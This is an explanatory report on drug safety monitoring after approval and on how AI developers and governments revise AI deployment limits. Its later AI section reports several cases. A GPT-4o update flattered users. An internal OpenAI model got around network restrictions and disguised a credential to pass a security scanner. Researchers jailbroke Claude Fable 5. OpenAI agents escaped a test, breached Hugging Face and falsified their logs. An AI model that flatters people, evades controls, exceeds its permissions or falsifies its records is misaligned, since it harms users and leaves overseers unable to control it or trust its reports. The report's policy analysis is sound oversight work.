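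*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), an update of Lasser's survey, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law that introduced company fees and review deadlines. There were 21.2 boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved before the law and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. Faster review could have caused the increase, but so could better monitoring or a greater readiness to warn.

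Lexchin found that between 3.9 and 4.4 percent of the drugs approved in Canada in each five-year period later left the market, so the rate hardly changed. But reports of suspected harm rose about ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. He reasoned that if detection had improved and withdrawals had not increased, review before approval might have become less strict, but he could not test this without the regulator's internal documents.

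More reports do not necessarily mean better detection, and the evidence that the withdrawal rate held steady is weaker than it looks. Each period had only five to seven withdrawals, so the true rate could have doubled without anyone noticing. The newest drugs had been on sale for only about four years when the count ended, little longer than the median time to withdrawal, while the oldest had been on sale for 23. Because an equal share of the newest drugs had already been withdrawn, the share eventually withdrawn might be higher.

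Doernberg and colleagues tested whether the powers Congress gave the FDA in 2007 made a difference. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 34 of 164 drugs approved before the law took effect (20.7 percent) and 57 of 396 approved afterwards (14.4 percent). The rate ratio was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.47 to 1.02), so the decrease could be due to chance. Among drugs with an action within five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 years.

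That shorter wait is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it leaves out drugs whose problems took more than five years to appear. When the researchers included all the drugs and adjusted for their characteristics, the difference in timing was not statistically significant. Dividing drugs by approval date may also hide some of the law's effect, because the FDA could use its new powers on drugs already on sale. A drug approved in 2006, for example, spent most of its first five years under the new rules.

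### Approvals close to a deadline

Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety actions as other drugs (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, though FDA staff disputed their data.

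Rushed reviewers might miss warning signs. But difficult applications also take longer to review, so they tend to reach the deadline even if nobody hurries, and the same difficulties may later lead to warnings. The result for quick approvals fits this second explanation. Downing's co-author Joseph Ross and his team suggested that some applications contained clearer evidence of safety.

The 2026 survey gives more support to the second explanation. Among drugs approved after October 2013, those with FDA reviews longer than 400 days had their first safety action in about a sixth of the time that other drugs took, and reviews that long are unlikely to have been rushed. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 3 to 73 percent of the time other drugs took, and neither survey could measure how difficult an application had been. Deadlines may still do some harm, but these figures can't show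 how much.

### From the first report to withdrawal

Onakpoya and colleagues surveyed 462 withdrawn drugs and searched the literature for the earliest report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median gap between that report and the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter of them took eight years or longer.

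Some of this gap was unavoidable. The researchers knew which reaction to look for, and the first report may have been a single unconvincing case that no regulator could reasonably have acted on. The survey also makes withdrawals in recent decades look faster than they were, because it ended in 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could appear in it only if it was withdrawn within eight years, so any slower withdrawals are missing. Even with this bias, the gap did not shorten consistently for drugs launched after 1960. When a harm was reported earlier, action did not follow the report any faster.

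The evidence behind withdrawals has improved. Among withdrawn products, case reports were the best evidence for 85 percent of those launched in the 1950s, 64 percent of those from the 1990s and 35 percent of those from 2000 to 2008, though the last figure covers only 26 products. Countries often disagreed about withdrawals, as they have over Tavneos. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide.

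Rofecoxib received its first warning in Canada after a typical wait, but was slow to leave the market after that. Of the 22 drugs that Lexchin studied, 11 had received a serious warning before they left the market. The median wait for that warning was 907 days, which was also rofecoxib's wait. The typical drug then left the market 329 days later, but rofecoxib stayed for another 895 days. Only two of the 11 drugs stayed longer after their warning.

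### Studies that the FDA ordered and did not get

A long delay between a warning and a decision is easier to defend if someone is collecting better evidence in the meantime. The FDA required at least one study after approval for 97 of 110 drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. The agency may now depend on these studies even more, because it approves drugs on less evidence than it used to. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that since 2017 approvals have most often rested on a single study.

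In September 2026 KFF Health News analysed federal records and found many required studies of drugs and devices behind schedule or overdue, including the safety study of Tavneos. A study reported by RAPS, the news service of a society for regulatory specialists, found more favourable results. It identified 88 safety or efficacy trials that companies were required to run on drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, and found that they had completed 76 (86 percent) by the end of 2023.

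The two accounts probably cover different studies. Only 59 of the 370 drugs in the RAPS report (16 percent) had a trial to count, whereas 88 percent of the earlier group of drugs had required studies. Most required studies must therefore have been left out of the count, perhaps because they were patient registries, laboratory work or analyses of health records, so the 86 percent is not the completion rate for everything the FDA orders. Companies published only 75 percent of the completed safety trials, compared with 94 percent of the completed efficacy trials.

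Researchers examined studies that the FDA had requested in 2009 and 2010 and found that, five to six years later, companies had completed 54 percent and not started 20 percent. FDA officials replied that the researchers had mixed legal requirements with voluntary commitments and ignored justified delays, RAPS reported. Some delays are justified, for instance when a disease is so rare that patients are hard to recruit, but even these leave doctors without the study's results when they choose a drug.

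Two of the surveys suggest that these studies find harms. Among the cancer drugs, 12 of 13 whose required trials included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. In the 2026 survey of all new drugs, drugs with a required study at approval had their first action in about a third of the usual time. But the FDA requires more studies of drugs that already worry it, so some of these warnings would have come anyway.

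### What doctors do after a warning

Most researchers study how doctors respond to a warning with an interrupted time series. They record prescriptions month by month, fit a trend to the months before the warning, and compare what happened next with a continuation of that trend. The usual model is

*Y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *Y* is the number of prescriptions in month *t*, *T* is the month of the warning, and *D* is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the warning, *c* is the jump or drop at the warning, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards.

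Suppose prescriptions for a hypothetical drug start at 50 per 1,000 people a month and rise by 0.5 each month until a warning comes after 24 months. They then drop by 6 at once and stay level at 56. The average for the two years before the warning was also about 56, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows no effect. But on the old trend, prescriptions would have reached 68 by month 36, so the model's estimate of the warning's effect is a shortfall of 12, or 18 percent.

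That answer depends on the assumption that the rise would have continued. Sales of a new drug usually level off eventually, and the warning might have come just as they did. The design also cannot separate the warning's effect from that of other events in the same months, such as newspaper coverage, a rival drug's launch or another regulator's decision. Researchers therefore add a comparison group that the warning should not affect. If the other events affected both groups equally, the difference between the groups is the effect of the warning. This fails when the warning also changes how the comparison group is treated.

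*Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of 16 drugs or drug classes and found that when the FDA warned about one group of patients, doctors often prescribed less to others too. When the FDA asked for closer monitoring, doctors generally prescribed the drug less, while monitoring rose only a little and not for long. Prescribing fell most after warnings about a single drug, presumably because doctors could often switch to a similar one. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants, so the findings partly reflect one unusual case.

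### The antidepressant warning and young people

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, concealed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. The FDA then pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4 percent of those taking the drugs and 2 percent of those taking placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

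In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The FDA advised doctors to watch young patients closely for worsening symptoms but did not forbid treatment. Untreated depression is a major cause of suicide, so the warning would backfire if it led doctors or parents to avoid treatment.

*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used an interrupted time series to analyze the records of 11 American health plans. The table compares the second year after the warnings with the level expected from earlier trends.

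| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs (95% interval) | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | −31% | +22% (5 to 39) | No clear change |
| Young adults | −24% | +34% (27 to 40) | No clear change |
| Older adults | −15% | +5% (−7 to 17) | No clear change |

The evidence for a fall in treatment is convincing. The fall was abrupt and largest in the youngest group, and it extended to older adults, whom the warning did not cover. The rise in poisonings is weaker evidence of harm. It amounted to about two extra cases per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults, or about 77 cases among 2.5 million people.

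Lu's team used these poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts because health plans recorded the cause of injuries unreliably. Catherine Barber and her colleagues at Harvard objected in the same journal that they were a bad substitute. Many poisonings with psychiatric drugs are accidents or misuse, and many people who attempt suicide take something else, such as ordinary painkillers. Barber's team also argued that national data on self-harm did not show a corresponding rise. Wider use of stimulants and sedatives could also have increased these poisonings without any change in suicidal behaviour.

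An abrupt fall in antidepressant prescriptions after the boxed warning may reflect publicity as much as the warning itself. Publicity about antidepressants and suicide began in 2003, when British regulators advised against most of these drugs for under-18s. The boxed warning came 15 days after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, when drug safety was constantly in the news.

Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed the 11 studies whose designs they considered strong enough. The studies found fewer doctor visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and less treatment after the warnings, followed by more poisonings and suicides. The warnings were meant to increase monitoring, but the one study that measured it found no increase. Soumerai also co-wrote the 2014 study, so the review is not an independent check on it. Other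 factors also affected later suicide rates, including the recession that began in late 2007. The evidence that the warnings reduced care is strong, but the evidence that they caused deaths is only suggestive.

### A restricted programme that did not restrict

One restricted-use programme covers fast-acting fentanyl, which patients take as a lozenge, tablet or spray absorbed through the mouth or nose. The products treat sudden bursts of pain in people with cancer who already take strong opioids around the clock. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone whose body is not used to opioids.

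From 2012 the FDA required a single safety programme for all transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl products. Prescribers and pharmacies had to enrol and show that they understood the risks, and patients had to sign an agreement. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) examined the makers' reports to the FDA, obtained through a freedom of information request. Surveys in those reports showed most participants knew the rules, but insurance claims suggested that 35 to 55 percent of patients were not tolerant to opioids and should not have received the drug.

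Insurance claims leave out opioids that patients received in hospital or paid for themselves, so the true share was probably lower. The reports also had no comparison group, and the programme may have prevented worse prescribing. Still, an error rate near a third is far too high for a drug that can kill with a single dose.

The fentanyl makers ran the programme and measured its success, although they lost a sale whenever a prescription was refused. One maker was Insys. In 2019 a jury convicted its founder and other executives of a racketeering scheme that included bribing doctors to prescribe its fentanyl spray. The programme was also weakly designed, because it checked whether doctors knew that patients had to be opioid-tolerant but not whether each patient was. By contrast, pharmacists supplying clozapine had to see a blood test result. In 2020 the FDA tightened the fentanyl programme by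 requiring prescribers to document patients' opioid tolerance.

### The cost of warning too late and too readily

Rofecoxib and the antidepressants seem to teach opposite lessons, one about a warning that came too late and the other about a warning that deterred too many patients. A simple calculation reconciles them. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected harm is real, *h* the extra harm to each patient if it is, and *b* what a patient loses by avoiding the drug. Steering patients away from the drug does more good than harm if

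*p* × *h* > *b*, or *p* > *b* / *h*

APPROVe found about 7 extra heart attacks and other clotting events per 1,000 patient-years on rofecoxib. If patients who switch to another painkiller suffer 2 additional harms of similar gravity, such as stomach bleeds, a regulator should discourage use once it puts the probability of the heart risk at 2/7, or about 29 percent. If patients had no good substitute and stopping caused harm equivalent to 10 such events, the threshold would be 10/7, which is more than 1. Even a proven risk would then justify informing and monitoring patients, but not discouraging use.

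People with arthritis could take another painkiller, but many young people with depression who did not get a drug seem to have got no treatment. The number of users also matters, because it affects how many people each month's delay can harm. Almost 20 million Americans had taken at least one of the five drugs that left the market between September 1997 and September 1998, according to California Healthline.

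A warning may change more than the behaviour it describes. Doctors asked to monitor patients may instead prescribe the drug less, and a boxed warning about adolescents may also affect the treatment of adults. An early warning in the ordinary Warnings section that gives specific advice and names an alternative is less likely to have these unintended effects than a boxed warning, but doctors may be more likely to overlook it.

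Before issuing a warning, the FDA could also decide which prescriptions, tests and injuries to count afterwards and when to review the results. Soumerai's team published its systematic review 20 years after the antidepressant warning. From health records, the agency could have seen within two or three years that treatment had fallen and monitoring had not risen, in time to reword the label for the same generation of patients.

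## How AI developers have changed limits after release

AI developers also set limits when they release a product and revise them once people are using it. These deployment limits are rules on who may use an AI system, for what, and with which safeguards. They may reserve a system for selected customers or block requests for help with hacking. The best-known systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks as unsupervised "agents". A model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the company can change it for every user within about a day, generally without asking anyone's permission.

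### Who can see the evidence

Field data are evidence from a product's actual use rather than from tests before release. The fullest field data on an AI system are its usage logs, which record what people asked and what the system did. Usually only the developer can read them, and only if it has kept them. When the American company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers' data to be stored for 30 days so it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic admitted that this policy had hurt it with customers.

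Outsiders can read public complaints and test released models, but they rarely see logs. Since January 2026, California has required some developers to report serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but CalMatters (2025) reported that the governor and legislators receive them, possibly with parts removed. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

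| Field data | Contents | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Conversations and agents' actions | The developer |
| User ratings | Thumbs up or down on single answers | The developer |
| Live comparisons (A/B tests) | Ratings and use of a new version, tried on a small group of users, against the old one | The developer, which may publish a summary |
| Public complaints | Users' posts and examples | Anyone |
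| Outside testing | Researchers' attempts to make a released model misbehave | The researchers and whoever they tell |
| Official incident reports | Often little more than a date and a short description | State officials, the governor and legislators |
| Outside investigations | Whatever the developer lets investigators examine | The investigators, then readers of their report |

### An update that flattered users

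In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Many users complained publicly. OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday and monitored feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

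Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had partly used to train the update. Those thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers, and a model trained on them will probably score well in a test that uses them.

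A live comparison can also miss a harm that affects few people. Suppose flattery endangers one user in 10,000 by encouraging a delusion. A test on 50,000 users would include about five people at risk, and some of them would press thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a general release could reach 50,000 people at risk.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also added tests for flattery, planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even small updates. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already ruled out flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that the company released a model that so clearly departed from its own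 goals.

### Pausing a model inside the company

OpenAI found a different kind of problem in a model it had not released to the public. The model could work unsupervised for very long periods, and OpenAI had credited it with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had allowed only limited, monitored internal use, which it then paused. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, explains the pause.

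Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on an internal chat service. It got around restrictions on its internet access and also posted them on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions required. In another test, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, but a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

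During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can halt one until the user has looked at it. The company then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

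OpenAI could pause the model without disrupting customers because it had restricted the model to monitored internal use. The evidence for restoring access is weaker. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause and no numbers from the replay. The replay covered only situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so it could not show how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself, and gave a low rating to a case in which the model tried without good reason to log in to computing resources belonging to other employees.

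### Claude Fable 5 and the government's order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

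The next day, Anthropic retreated from covert limits on Fable 5's capabilities after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Covert limits make complaints less informative, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether a restriction or a weakness in the model caused it.

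On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which relied on a 2018 export control law, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

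The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a technique known as a jailbreak. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still have got the same help from other models during the suspension.

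That is a strong argument about the one technique, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government could not have known on 12 June whether the bypass would lead to worse ones. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a broad bypass could have exposed far more dangerous abilities. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of outside and internal testing had not found a broad bypass. The letter with the order gave no details of the government's concern, and when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote only that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

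Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, users get a notice and an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. If one programming request in 10,000 were part of an attack, a classifier that wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless requests would stop about 100 of them for every attack it caught. Anthropic did not publish the real rates.

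On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks. In the same period, OpenAI agreed to a similar government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

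Anthropic and other companies have since begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability. But it might score high for ease of use, because it consisted essentially of asking the model to fix the flaws in software. The proposal did not include a way to combine the four scores, and a government and a developer could still disagree about a case like this one.

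### Who reported the Hugging Face breach, and who reviewed it

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and data. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, for which it had switched off some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI's account of the long-running model, published on 20 July, did not mention the breach, and its assurance covered monitored internal use, not tests of this kind.

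OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. Investigators who rely on such logs therefore also need records that the agents cannot alter.

OpenAI also set the terms of the review, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did but little about why the company failed to stop them. A METR employee later told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

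OpenAI responded with stricter internal rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it linked the need for better monitoring and containment to the breach and to early evidence about the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit could reveal internal documents that the voluntary review did not cover.

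### Duties to report incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

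The state did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if all of these conditions hold:

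- the model used deceptive techniques against the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour
- the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The breach arguably met the first two, but the third is doubtful because the damage was small and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what the incident implies for the public, until someone has investigated. The law thus requires developers to know in advance what the reports are meant to reveal. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when they cause no harm, sending a short notice first and the details later so that paperwork doesn't delay the repair.

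The emergency office answered that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, and too many reports could bury the important ones. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as largely a way to give policymakers evidence for later rules. A reporting rule that doesn't cover agents escaping a test and attacking another company serves that purpose poorly.

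New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they would leave the same gap. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. The Act's reporting duty applies to models on the EU market, so it is unclear how far it covers a model that its developer uses only in-house.

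| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

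The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Powers to stop a system

The EU has the broadest power over models already on sale. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

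The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but the government was still able to issue the order on Fable 5 within days, using a law written to keep technology from foreigners. An export order is a clumsy safety measure, since in principle this one left American users free to use the same bypass. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and said that this order met none of those conditions.

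California can fine developers that break SB 53 but has no power to shut a model down. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, though he has an interest in defending the bill.

OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked in August 2026 for a stronger SB 53. In September Newsom ordered officials to prepare recommendations, and in October OpenAI and Anthropic each sent him proposals. The Russian report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) ("Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different ways of stopping dangerous AI") compares their proposals. Anthropic would let the state attorney general ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's public release, internal use or further development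 once independent assessors had confirmed a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency controls and use them when a threat arises.

Under OpenAI's plan, the company makes the first decision. It can act fastest but loses money by acting. OpenAI also pointed out that no single switch would work for every system. Depending on the danger, a company might have to stop training, isolate one agent or cut off its network access. A developer also cannot always switch off copies of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's files and run them on their own computers.

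The state's recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further than either company's plan. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, much as the US health secretary can suspend a drug before a hearing. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

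Other recommendations would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would count more kinds of incident as critical. The state would license outside auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors would not depend for work on the companies they examine, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

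## What drug safety can and cannot teach about revising AI limits

Some people who compare AI with medicines want developers to prove a model is safe before release, as the FDA requires for a drug. Others want to copy how regulators collect reports of harm and revise a drug's limits after approval. Rofecoxib and the other drug cases are more relevant to monitoring than to licensing.

### The arguments for borrowing from drug safety

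Licensing has had more political attention. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* (2024), argued that governments should seriously consider licensing the most powerful models, and listed steps to take first. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said new models should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out any mandatory licence. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for drug-style approval again, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

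Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, makes a detailed case for copying drug monitoring after release. He points out that AI rules mostly apply to the training of a model, although a model can gain abilities later, for instance when a customer connects it to tools and lets it work in a loop. He draws three lessons from the databases of suspected drug harms:

- Regulators should monitor the system as people actually use it, not only as it was at release.
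- A regulator can run the reporting system itself, so that a company with something to hide does not control it.
- The system must pick out the few severe harms from many minor ones, because those need a fast response.

Cerivastatin supports the advice to monitor a product in use. The drug was most dangerous for the few users who also took gemfibrozil, and an AI model that is harmless in a chat window may likewise become dangerous when a customer gives it passwords and tools. The drug cases give less reason to rely on a database run by the regulator, because it contains only what people send to it. The FDA had one throughout the Vioxx years, yet Merck's internal analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials reached the agency about two years late.

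Other papers borrow less from drug safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step towards judging the benefits and costs of regulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research as a model for independent review where a company's incentives conflict with public welfare. It adds that AI abilities change quickly, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI system than in a clinical trial.

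### Where AI systems differ from drugs

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 29 researchers who often compared medical AI with drugs. They found the comparison useful but warned against taking it too far, because an AI system may change through updates, retraining or new kinds of data, whereas a drug's chemical composition is stable. They still think researchers can measure an AI system's effect on patients, just as they can measure the effect of a drug whose mechanism they do not understand.

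The FDA already regulates software that changes. It has finalised guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices, according to The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), and has authorised more than 1,250 such devices, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The latter rates the agency's powers to recall and modify devices as strong, but its monitoring after release as weaker than its review beforehand, because that monitoring relies heavily on the makers' own reports. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Weak monitoring after approval, a long-standing problem in drug regulation, evidently affects software too.

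Generative AI, which produces text or images, makes the problem harder. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. Their behaviour can change with the underlying model, the prompts or the safeguards. Nobody can test every question users might ask, so the agency is considering assessing the devices more the way examiners assess doctors, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A maker would first test the device's knowledge and safety behaviour, then show that it works in real or realistic practice.

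Another answer to constant change is a licence that expires. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) suggested this for medical systems that nobody can monitor reliably. The developer would have to validate the system again to keep selling it. The drug cases suggest that an expiry date would also change who gains from delay. Amgen earns money from Tavneos for as long as the withdrawal process lasts, whereas a company whose licence is about to lapse wants a quick decision. But a late form or a slow regulator could cut off people who depend on the product, as the clozapine programme sometimes did.

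Frequent updates leave less time to gather evidence, but the number of users may make up for this. Suppose a harm strikes one user in 100,000 each year, and an update that doubles the rate goes to half of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. By the standard formula, an investigator needs about 65 cases to detect the doubling:

65 / 0.000015 ≈ 4.3 million user-years, or just over three days of use

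Americans took more than five years to accumulate about 7.3 million patient-years on rofecoxib. Calculating a rate of harm from AI use would require someone to record every case and know which version the user had. OpenAI does not normally learn when a user is hospitalized, and the hospital does not see the conversations. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) identifies such separate stores of data as an obstacle to monitoring health AI.

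The Vioxx case has no good equivalent of deliberate misuse. Attackers look for ways around a new safeguard, and harm can increase suddenly once one of them publishes a method. The rule of three assumes that future users will resemble those already observed, so a million harmless conversations are weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do. The fentanyl case is closer, because the doctors Insys bribed also had a reason to evade the limits.

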